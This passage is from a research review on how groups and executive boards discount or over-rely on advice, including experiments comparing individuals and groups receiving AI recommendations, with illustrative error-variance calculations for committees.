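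Individuals and groups both preferred information that supported their choice, and groups preferred it more strongly when more of their members had initially favoured the same option. A second experiment found the same with managers. The third compared each group's requests with what its members had asked for individually. When all members had chosen the same option, the group's requests were more one-sided than the members' own requests predicted. When opinions were mixed, they were less one-sided. The like-minded groups' greater commitment and confidence statistically accounted for the difference.

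Larson and colleagues predicted a similar pattern for advice, in which groups that agree do worse than individuals and groups that disagree do better. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, review work with groups of two to seven people, not just pairs, and report that the bias appears after preliminary group decisions.

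Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, changed groups' confidence, which the advice researchers had only measured. They put Munich students into groups of three who all took the same side on whether to shorten schooling by a year. Some groups first listed reasons why they were especially qualified to decide, and others listed reasons why the decision would be hard for them. After about ten minutes of discussion, each group made a preliminary decision and rated its confidence, which averaged 8.7 out of 10 in the groups that had listed their qualifications and 7.4 in the others.

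The groups then learned that they would have to write an essay justifying their decision or refute opposing arguments in a written debate. To prepare, they could ask to read any of ten expert statements, five on each side. These are the average numbers of statements they asked for.

| Confidence | Expected task | Supporting | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Justify the decision | 3.25 | 1.13 |
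| Moderate | Refute counterarguments | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| High | Justify the decision | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| High | Refute counterarguments | 3.00 | 0.88 |

When groups were about to face counterarguments, and so had good reason to read them first, the moderately confident groups did so but the highly confident ones did not. Raising confidence made little difference to groups that only had to justify themselves, because they mostly read supporting statements anyway.

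Each row contains only eight groups, and the key interaction was barely significant (p = .046). Two earlier experiments in the same paper showed a similar pattern. In one, 44 groups of trainee sergeants at a German naval college decided whether the country should have a professional army. Half of the groups rated their confidence at the maximum of 10. On average, the groups asked for 2.34 supporting statements and 0.86 conflicting ones. Expecting a debate did not lead them to ask for more conflicting statements.

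Because the experimenters raised some groups' confidence themselves, this is better evidence than any of the advice experiments provide that confidence makes groups less open to outside information. It is compatible with the finding that confidence explains only a tenth of the gap in advice taking between pairs and individuals. If pairs are only slightly more confident than individuals, confidence could strongly affect how open a group is and still explain little of that gap. But every group had already agreed on a decision before it chose what to read, so the experiment cannot show whether a confident group that had not yet agreed would be just as unreceptive.

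### The order of events a committee could choose

A committee can arrange private estimates, discussion and advice in several ways, and the experiments cover some of them.

| Order | What experiments with pairs found |
|---|---|
| Discuss and agree, then hear advice | Pairs gave advice about two thirds of an individual's weight |
| Write private estimates, discuss and agree, then hear advice | First answers were more accurate overall on the percentage questions, but the weight of advice was about the same |
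| Write private estimates, hear advice, then discuss and agree | Larson and colleagues predicted a greater weight than an individual's when members disagree, and report support for most of their hypotheses |

The last order looks best, but the evidence is stronger for some of its steps than for others. The independent pairs in 2019 still agreed on a joint answer before they saw the advice, and agreeing may have undone any openness they had gained by writing separately. If disagreement makes a group open to advice, private estimates could help by revealing it before members smooth it over. Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2000) likewise describe diversity of opinion as a way to counteract one-sided search for information.

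Some established group methods already begin with separate estimates. *Learning While Deciding in Groups* (Tindale and Winget, 2017) reviews the Delphi technique, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them after a facilitator shares an anonymous summary. Delphi groups do better than single individuals and at least as well as groups that meet face to face. In the related nominal group technique, members discuss the summary openly. A facilitator could include an outside adviser's estimate alongside the members' estimates in the summary, which might stop members from treating it as a challenge to the committee. This is a guess, because the research on these methods concerns members' own opinions.

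One drawback of writing down an estimate is that it gives each member a position to defend. Tindale and Winget report that Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) drastically reduced the discounting of advice by making judges choose their first positions with almost no information. Tindale and Winget also report that groups perform better if they exchange all their information before discussing preferences. In Heath and Gonzalez's third study, building a case made people more confident, which suggests that members should write down a number without a case for it.

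The committee could avoid the problem by hearing the adviser before anyone has an opinion, as in some experiments with AI advisers. But the members might then all anchor on the adviser's number and lose the benefit of judging separately. The evidence from individuals is mixed on whether people follow advice they see first. Kämmer and colleagues report that seeing it first draws people closer to it, whereas Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in five studies comparing the two orders that people who saw advice first adjusted away from it.

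Another advantage of asking for advice before agreeing is that the committee has no shared view to reveal. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, contrast an open question about how long a project will take with one that adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" The second question encourages the adviser to start from eight weeks. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) notes that advice improves accuracy most when advisers judge independently, and that people sometimes undermine that independence by sharing their preliminary conclusions. An adviser swayed towards the committee's answer will seem to confirm it while adding little information.

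The least tested step is whether listening more makes groups more accurate. Larson and colleagues' hypotheses were about discounting, and giving advice more weight helps only if the adviser is accurate enough to deserve it. Suppose two members have unrelated errors, and their adviser's errors are typically twice as large as theirs. If a single member's error variance is 1, the pair's own answer has an error variance of 0.50. Giving the adviser a weight of 0.2, as pairs usually do, reduces it slightly to 0.48, but a weight of one third raises it to 0.67. A committee that became more open to advice without knowing how good its adviser was could therefore do worse than if it had ignored the advice.

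## Whether groups discount an AI adviser

In the experiments described so far, judges got advice from other people, usually strangers whose record they did not know. AI advisers, by contrast, often have more knowledge than the person asking, users can sometimes check their record on similar questions, and following their advice does not mean giving way to a colleague. Two experiments gave groups and individuals the same AI advice. In the larger one, groups followed the advice more than individuals did, but in the smaller one, the researchers inferred that groups relied on it less.

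### How much weight individuals give AI advice

Whether groups discount an AI adviser depends partly on how much weight a single person gives it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The researchers pooled all the revisions and estimated that participants gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI system (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79) and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI system (0.36 to 0.70). People typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's estimate.

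The difference is much smaller on the usual measure, which calculates the weight of advice separately for each forecast. On this measure, participants gave the personal AI a weight of 0.41 and a human expert 0.44, both within the range that Bailey and colleagues found for human advisers. The two measures can differ because a single fitted weight probably depends most on the forecasts where the advice was far from the first estimate. People may therefore treat an AI system much as they treat a human expert, and 0.65 is too high a baseline to compare with the earlier experiments on pairs.

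When participants saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the company's system, 0.28 for the personal one and 0.35 for their own first forecast. Their first forecast had also received a weight of 0.35 when they saw only the company's system.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes experiments in which lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, although this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Seventy national-security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 lay people did, and they heavily discounted all the advice they received. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so the professionals' habits may have changed.

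Discounting advice reduces accuracy more when the adviser is good. Suppose an AI system's errors are typically half as large as one person's and unrelated to them, and that pairs give its advice two thirds of the weight individuals do, as they do with human advisers. If an individual gives it a weight of 0.65, a pair gives it 0.43. Taking one person's error variance as 1, the individual ends with an error variance of 0.23. The pair ends with 0.21 if its members' errors are unrelated, but with 0.29, worse than the individual, if those errors have a correlation of 0.5.

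### Groups that followed a risk-scoring tool more

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Each case came with a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, an older commercial risk-scoring tool that several American states have used. Participants first did eight practice cases with feedback, and the tool was right on five of them. They then did six cases that counted, with a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer. Some participants decided alone, while others worked in groups of two or three that discussed each case in an online chatroom and had to agree on a prediction.

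| | 93 individuals | 92 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction matched the tool's | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the tool when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Every difference except the one in accuracy was statistically significant. Groups over-relied on the tool more than individuals did and under-relied on it less, and they were no better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. Individuals matched the tool 63 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 10 points, compared with 8 points for groups.

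Following the tool more often was still reasonable on these cases. The tool was right about 57 percent of the time on the pool the cases came from, while people in a pilot study who judged the cases without it were right 47.5 percent of the time. Someone who copied all of the tool's predictions would have done about as well as the average group.

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs to see how the tool influenced the groups. Each chat opened with a message giving the tool's prediction, and many groups began by discussing whether they agreed with it. Other groups cited it to support an opinion a member already held. Some groups used it to break the tie when members could not persuade one another. In one chat, after two members disagreed about a man charged with stealing a car, the third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

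Tie-breaking could account for the whole difference. If each member privately agreed with the tool 60 percent of the time, as the individuals did, and independently of the others, the members of a pair would disagree with each other on 48 percent of cases. Pairs that settled every disagreement in the tool's favour would follow it on 84 percent of cases, and groups of three that took a majority vote would follow it on 65 percent. Because some members dropped out, the experiment had 43 pairs and 49 groups of three. Together they would follow the tool on 74 percent of cases, close to the observed 73 percent. This is only an illustration, since members' opinions were probably correlated, which makes disagreements rarer, and at least one group of three also used the tool to break a tie.

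A pair that breaks ties this way is in effect taking a majority vote among three opinions, which is the right way to treat a peer's opinion if every opinion counts equally. But the members had seen the tool's prediction before they formed their own views, so it also influenced their votes and counted for more than one of the three.

People may also find an AI system a more acceptable tiebreaker than another person. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which consumers were less averse to algorithms when they decided jointly than when they decided alone. A stronger preference for neutrality accounted for this, and people were more likely to use an algorithm when the partners had different goals. The studies measured which recommender people chose, so they do not show how far a pair would move towards the algorithm's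 recommendation.

Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members had opposing views about how race and the seriousness of a charge affect the risk of reoffending matched the tool 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for groups whose members had similar views. This is hard to reconcile with tie-breaking, because if groups mainly used the tool to settle disagreements, those with opposing views should have used it more. However, there were only 13 such groups against 79 others, and Chiang and colleagues warn against making too much of this exploratory result. Most of the 13 were probably pairs, because a group of three counted as having opposing views only if each member's views opposed those of both others.

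When groups rejected a wrong prediction from the AI tool and got the case right, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that a group accepts the tool's prediction when its members have weak and conflicting opinions and rejects it when one member strongly disagrees.

Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Twenty-two of the 93 individuals had been assigned to groups but worked alone because no group formed in time, although individuals and groups behaved much alike on the practice cases. The experiment also had no groups that worked without the tool. Pilot participants who never saw its predictions matched them 42 percent of the time, but a group that talks a case through might match them more or less often.

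Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with groups accepting algorithms but does not test whether they do. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in an American child-protection agency, where teams of mostly four to six workers used an algorithm when making decisions about investigations. The researchers observed the teams' discussions and thought that members encouraged one another to keep using the tool. The estimated benefits were larger in bigger teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. State law required the agency to decide in teams, so the experiment could not compare teams with individuals.

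### Teams that relied less on a simulated chatbot

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that offered an answer and an explanation for each. The researchers made the chatbot's first nine answers correct so that participants would come to trust it, then spread six wrong answers over the last ten puzzles.

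Everyone first answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence. Twenty-two students then saw the chatbot's answer and gave a final answer by themselves. The rest worked in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The others discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to settle on a final one. Natali and colleagues report six teams, but their statistics imply seven, with three seeing the chatbot's answer first and four talking first.

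Natali and colleagues counted how often a participant or team abandoned a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, which they call automation bias. Teams did this significantly less often than individuals, but kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about as often. Teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer were misled less often than teams that saw it first, but they more often kept a wrong answer when the chatbot was right.

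Individuals' final answers were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for teams that talked first and 79 percent for teams that saw the chatbot's answer first. The chatbot alone scored 68 percent, and neither kind of team beat it by a statistically significant margin. With only three or four teams of each kind, the difference between them is too small to interpret.

Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers still improves performance more than AI does, but their figures for the four teams that talked first suggest otherwise. Combining each team's private answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors on 76 puzzles. The teams made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's answers, although that last step included another minute of talk.

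### Whether agreeing first explains the conflict

The two experiments differ in almost everything that might affect how a group uses advice.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this defendant reoffend? | Logic puzzles |
| Before seeing the AI's answer | Nobody gave an answer | Everyone answered alone, and some teams also agreed on an answer |
| Groups | 92 groups of two or three, in an online chat | Six or seven teams of four, in person |
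| AI's accuracy | About 57% | 68%, with the first nine answers right |
| Measure of reliance | Final answer matches the AI's | Change from the first answer to the final one |
| Finding | Groups followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong | Teams were misled less often |

Some of the conflict could come from the measures alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, but researchers have to decide what counts as accepting. Suppose a person would have wrongly predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and the tool makes the same prediction. Chiang and colleagues count this as over-reliance, but Natali and colleagues do not count it as automation bias, because the tool did not change the answer. Natali and colleagues' measure has a different flaw for teams that saw the chatbot's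 answer before talking. Those teams had no joint first answer, so the researchers calculated one from the members' private answers. As a result, a team that gave up a right answer because of its own discussion would count as misled by the chatbot.

Consensus before advice may explain the conflicting results. Unlike the pairs in the 2012 and 2019 experiments, Chiang and colleagues' groups had no answer to defend when they saw the tool's prediction, and they followed it more than individuals did. In the logic experiment, teams that agreed on an answer first also relied on the chatbot less than teams that saw its answer before talking. Larson and colleagues had predicted this kind of pattern for human advisers, but it is only a hypothesis for AI advice because neither experiment gave groups and individuals the same AI advice both before and after they had settled on an answer.

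The order of events matters for individuals too. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people predicted whether contestants on a television game show would cooperate, and an algorithm flagged some of the videos. They relied significantly more on flags they saw before watching a video than on flags they saw afterwards. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and Tan report that people making medical diagnoses were better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice when they got it after making their own diagnosis rather than before. In Chiang and colleagues' study, individuals as well as groups saw the tool's prediction first. Whether consensus came before advice can therefore explain why the groups followed the advice more only if seeing the prediction first affects groups more strongly than individuals.

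*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper, comes closest to testing this, but it did not include individuals working alone. In its two laboratory studies, teams made predictions and received an algorithm's advice either earlier or later in their work. Teams adopted early advice more readily, which improved their decisions, but they also made less effort to understand the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, the greater reliance and reduced effort together made their decisions worse.

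The kind of question may also explain the difference. A team member who spots the flaw in the chatbot's reasoning about a logic puzzle can show it to the others, but nobody can demonstrate that a stranger will not reoffend. Groups might catch an AI system's mistakes where they can check its answers and defer to it where they can't. If so, teams solving puzzles should reject wrong advice more often than individuals but accept right advice about as often. If agreeing on an answer first made teams less open to advice, they should reject both right and wrong advice more often. The teams as a whole fit the first prediction when compared with individuals. But teams that talked first rejected both kinds of advice more often than teams that saw the chatbot's answer first, which fits the second. Both effects may be real, but seven teams are too few to establish either.

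There is some evidence from quiz teams that groups can still use AI advice after agreeing on an answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI systems as teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with their confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams and AI systems did better together than either did alone. Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent. These players had an advantage, because quiz experts can often recognise the right answer when they see it.

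The teams were much less open when one of the two AI systems repeated their mistake. Under-reliance was then 64.5 percent, and the strongest teams were especially prone to it. This figure probably has a different denominator from the 3.9 percent, so comparing the two does not show how much under-reliance rose. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups that have agreed on an option prefer information that supports it, and a committee with two AI advisers will sometimes get that support from one of them.

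An experiment that could separate the explanations would give groups and individuals the same AI advice, vary whether it arrives before or after their first answer, and include some questions whose answers participants can check and some they can't. It would also include groups that get no advice, to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of talking.

### AI as a devil's advocate

Schultze and colleagues suggested that a devil's advocate might help a pair notice the errors its members share. Few people enjoy that role, particularly in front of a superior, so some researchers have given it to an AI system, which questions the group's thinking instead of recommending an answer.

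Researchers have tested this mostly with groups whose members hold different information. In a hidden-profile task, each member knows some facts that the others don't, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, but an AI system that has all the facts can make up for this. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) compared 81 teams and found that those with such an AI teammate decided more accurately than teams without one. When the AI system had only part of the information, as each person did, the teams mistrusted it and did no better than human teams. Most advisers also have only part of the information, so teams may make least use of the AI systems that most resemble ordinary advisers.

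Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI system that did not know the answer. Their 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates by online chat, and 92 of them had help from GPT-5, a large language model. Whenever a member sent a message, the model rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative to the emerging choice. It then posted the highest-rated message if the rating was above 70 out of 100. It wrote to the whole group in half of the 92 groups and to each member privately in the other half.

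Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57 percent) with either form of help. Most groups with help received a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of those groups also received summaries, so the experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed.

Some of the gain may also come from members agreeing more often. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the model's help. When the model's messages went to everyone, groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. Private messages did not significantly increase this number.

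An AI devil's advocate may help dissenters more than it improves the group's decision. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model argued against the emerging view in groups that included a junior member. The junior members felt less isolated, and one said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But they described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and one thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI if the outcome would be the same. The researchers suggest that moderate challenge improves a group's thinking, while too much overloads its members.

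None of these studies compared groups with individuals or measured whether a devil's advocate made a group give an outside estimate more weight. Their results suggest that an AI system can help a group make better use of the information its members already have. Correcting errors that all the members share is a separate problem, and a harder one for a system that only responds to the discussion.

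### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

An organisation can collect a committee's estimate and an AI system's estimate separately and combine them by a rule, instead of letting the committee decide how much weight the system deserves. Because the committee never sees the system's estimate, it cannot resist that advice after agreeing on an answer, and the order in which the two estimates are made no longer matters.

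The formula for error variance shows when this would help. Suppose each member of a pair has an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the pair's own answer has an error variance of 0.75. Suppose also that the AI system's errors are unrelated to theirs. The table shows the error variance of the final answer if the pair gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.2, as pairs usually do with a human adviser, if a rule averages the two estimates with equal weight, and if someone knows and applies the best weight.

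| AI's typical error compared with a member's | Pair gives it a weight of 0.2 | Equal average | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.64 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| The same | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Half as large | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Averaging is better than the pair's usual habit unless the AI system's typical error is more than about 18 percent larger than a member's. Averaging halves the error variance when the system is good, but when the system is poor it is worse than ignoring the system, which would leave an error variance of 0.75. An organisation therefore needs to know the system's record on similar questions before it adopts averaging as a rule. A sceptical pair is partly protected from a poor system because it is reluctant to use the advice.

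These are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that the AI system and the pair make unrelated errors. That assumption is doubtful if the members used the same system to prepare for the meeting. If they share the system's mistakes, averaging will not remove them.

Some evidence suggests that combining judgments can help. Natali and colleagues cite earlier work on radiologists which found that people who do worse than an AI system individually can beat it by majority vote. Additional AI advisers seem to help only up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals made predictions with advice from one, three or five AI systems. Three were better than one on two of the tasks, and five brought no further gain. Chiang and colleagues found that mixed groups and COMPAS leaned in opposite directions when judging Black and White defendants. They therefore propose combining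 the decisions of mixed groups with those of an AI system, but they did not test this.

Many committees choose between options, which rules out averaging. They could instead take the answer of whichever is more confident, the members or the AI system, as Koriat did with pairs of people. Gor and colleagues' results suggest that the system's stated confidence is a poor guide to that choice. When the quiz teams and an AI system disagreed, using the system's confidence score to choose between them did little better than chance.

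## What the findings predict for executive committees and boards

An executive committee is the group of senior managers who run a company with its chief executive. A board of directors oversees them, usually includes some people from outside the company, and can dismiss the chief executive. Both bodies take advice from consultants, banks and lawyers, and both are quite different from a pair of students agreeing on an estimate of Hamburg's population.

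Executive committees and boards differ from the laboratory pairs in at least four ways. One member has more power than the rest. Members may have spent much of their careers together. Management has often settled on a proposal before an adviser or the board sees it. People can lose their jobs over a bad answer, whereas laboratory participants lose a few euros.

### A chief executive who has the last word

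*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes people less willing to use advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Everyone rated their confidence, saw another person's estimates and could revise their own.

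People who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. Feeling powerful lowered the weight by almost as much as working in a pair does. Those who had written about having power were also more confident, although their first estimates were no more accurate.

The advice in that experiment was always right, so taking more of it could only help. In a further experiment, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities, and the advice came from other students' actual answers. Powerful students gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the others gave it 0.25. The powerful students' final errors averaged $10,015, against $8,748 for the others, a marginally significant difference (p = .086). If everyone had simply averaged their own estimate with the advice,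 the errors would have been $8,473 and $8,250. Poor use of the advice therefore added $1,542 to the powerful students' errors and $498 to the others' (p = .013).

See and colleagues think confidence explains the effect of power on advice taking. Adjusting for confidence reduced that effect by about half in the tuition experiment but only by about an eighth in the coin experiment, so something else is probably involved too, as it is with pairs.

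One study surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of them still in full-time work. Those who reported having more power at work got slightly lower ratings from their colleagues for taking advice, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as whether the colleagues thought them good leaders. The participants were 28 years old on average and the unadjusted correlation was only −0.09, so this is weak evidence about chief executives.

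Expertise alone may not be enough for an adviser to sway a powerful board member. In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012), participants who had written about lacking power gave more weight to advisers who had practised the task than to advisers who had not. Participants who had written about having power discounted both equally. They kept their own estimate unchanged on 76 percent of judgments when the adviser had practised, compared with 9 percent for the low-power participants. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people treat an expert as a rival. In their last experiment, powerful participants who were led to feel cooperative towards the adviser did give experts more weight than novices.

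If this is right, powerful people lose the most by discounting advice when their advisers are best. But there are two reasons for caution. In the experiment with practised advisers, the average weight on advice was 0.14 with power and 0.63 without, a gap of 49 points, while See and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 9 points with much the same writing exercise. Concerns about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, a co-author of the 2012 experiments, have also led some of her co-authors to set up Many Co-Authors, a website that collects co-authors' reports on the data behind each of her papers. These concerns don't show that anything is wrong with the 2012 experiments, but See and colleagues' smaller effect is the safer one to use.

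Both sets of experiments tested people working alone, for whom power was a memory they had just written about. A chief executive has real power for years, which might strengthen the effect, and also has experience, which might justify some of the confidence. What power does inside a group is a separate matter. Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, report three studies in which leaders who felt powerful dominated the talking, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the leader formally held the position, as a chief executive does. (Gino is a co-author of this paper too.)

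When a committee defers to its chief executive, its answer is close to one person's answer, so it should take as much outside advice as one person should. But the chief executive may be less inclined than most people to take it.

### Whose advice reaches the committee

Chief executives, unlike judges in the experiments, choose whom to ask for advice. McDonald and Westphal's *Getting By With The Advice Of Their Friends* (2003) combined a large survey of chief executives' advice contacts with records of company performance and strategy. It reports that chief executives of companies that had done relatively badly sought more advice from executives at other firms who were their friends or similar to them, and less from those who were acquaintances or unlike them. Their companies were then less likely to change strategy. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes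 a similar pattern inside companies, where chief executives facing poor results consult internal advisers who are less likely to offer fresh insight.

The survey is also some of the best available evidence on how people take advice when the consequences are real. Poor results seem to have narrowed the range of people whom chief executives asked, though the survey can't prove that poor results were the cause. Laboratory experiments add little because their stakes are so small. See and colleagues offered about half of the students in their tuition experiment a chance to win a $50 gift card for accuracy, and it made no difference.

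The formula for the best weight shows why the choice of adviser matters. If a committee has seven equally good members, each with an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the committee's own answer has an error variance of 0.57. An equally good adviser who thinks like the members, with errors that also have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs, should get a weight of one eighth, which lowers the error variance only to 0.56. An equally good adviser whose errors are unrelated to the members' could lower it to 0.36, and would lower it to 0.49 even with a weight of only 0.075. This is arithmetic and not a finding, but it suggests that a committee gains more from giving a little weight to an adviser with unrelated errors than from giving the best weight to one who thinks like its members.

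Boards may have some influence on the outside advice that chief executives seek. *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) links this advice-seeking to how a company is governed and to better company performance.

Long-standing colleagues can also mislead a chief executive by agreeing too readily. *Set up for a Fall*, which draws on a survey of American chief executives and other top managers, reports that chief executives whose colleagues flattered them and conformed to their opinions became more overconfident in their strategic judgment, and were then less likely to make a needed change of strategy after poor results. Schultze and colleagues think that pairs overlook how far their members' opinions overlap. Overlap is even harder to notice when colleagues agree out of politeness, because seven people seem to have reached a view that perhaps only two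 or three hold.

In field research, Menon and Pfeffer (2003) found firms whose managers valued knowledge from outside the company more than knowledge from inside it. This can be consistent with groups shutting outsiders out, because a manager who prefers a consultant's report to one by the company's own analysts is comparing two other people's opinions, while the experiments on pairs measure how far people will move from their own opinion. Soll and Mannes found that people treat the two situations differently. An executive committee could therefore prefer consultants to its own staff and still give the consultants too little weight once it has taken a position.

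### Proposals that management has already agreed

The order in which people form opinions probably differs between executive committees and boards. The results from pairs apply most directly when an executive committee debates a takeover and agrees on a price before asking a bank to check that price. They predict that the committee will adjust its price too little in response to the bank's advice. The committee may also ask for the wrong help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members had all chosen the same option asked mostly for information that supported it.

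Unlike executives, outside directors often first meet the question in management's proposal, so they have no estimate of their own to defend. The proposal works like advice given before a first estimate, which Kämmer and colleagues report draws people closer to the adviser's number. The research therefore suggests that executives will rely too little on outsiders and that directors will rely too much on executives. The prediction for directors is less certain, partly because the evidence on advice seen first is mixed and partly because directors know that management has an interest in the answer.

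A bank's second opinion may help directors less than it seems to. If management told the bank what price it had in mind, the bank may have started its estimate from that price, as Reif and colleagues' work on anchors in requests for advice suggests. The board then gets two figures with the same error. A board could lower this risk by appointing its own adviser and withholding management's figure until the adviser has produced an estimate.

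### Managers with ChatGPT

Two recent experiments gave AI systems to working managers. Neither involved a board, and neither measured weight of advice.

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each participant saw a recent price chart and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone forecast again.

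The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the people who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while discussion had made forecasts more accurate.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than a sample of 300 would suggest, because the participants were all forecasting one share price. Forecasts became less accurate when people raised them and more accurate when they lowered them, so the price presumably ended up below what most people had first expected. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the same behaviour would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic, though only about one fast-rising stock and with a version of ChatGPT that lacked current market data.

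Independent evidence gives reason to expect the optimism, though. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, reports that language models rank stocks largely by extrapolating from past returns, that they are overly optimistic, and that better prompts reduce the extrapolation only modestly. People have the same biases, so an AI adviser may make the same mistakes as the committee it advises, which would limit how much it can correct them.

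Parra-Moyano and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT made people overconfident and that discussion made them less so. They treated a forecast with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but somebody might give one by copying a figure from ChatGPT's answer. Heath and Gonzalez, by contrast, found that talking to others made people more confident, including about sports predictions. Perhaps colleagues are more likely to voice doubts about a soaring share price than about a sports fixture.

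No group in the experiment used ChatGPT together, so the results do not show whether a committee would have resisted the optimism. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which some pairs did use an AI tool together. It analyses the work of 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed ideas for real problems in their own business units during a one-day workshop. They worked alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing how people had worked.

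| Who did the work | Quality compared with individuals without AI |
|---|---|
| Pairs without AI | +0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | +0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | +0.39 |

The units are standard deviations. Adding a second person improved the work done without AI but made almost no difference to the work done with it. The difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant.

Boards mainly choose among proposals that other people have written, so the result on choosing ideas may matter more to them. Each individual or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people using AI and 20 percent for guessing. The ideas people chose with AI were still better, because all their ideas were better. But when a management team uses AI to polish its proposals, that doesn't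 help the board choose among them.

In the experiment, research specialists working without AI leaned towards technical ideas and commercial specialists towards commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues count this as a benefit because each person's proposals became more balanced. But it could be a problem for a committee that relies on its finance director and its head of research to see different things, because they may make the same mistakes if both prepare with the same system.

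### A committee of seven with an AI adviser

Arithmetic can show how much might be at stake. The numbers below are an illustration and come from no experiment.

The committee described above has seven members, an error correlation of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.57 for its own answer. Its AI adviser typically makes errors half as large as one member's, so the adviser's error variance is 0.25, and those errors are unrelated to the members'. The best weight for the advice is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.25), or 0.70, which would reduce the committee's error variance to 0.17.

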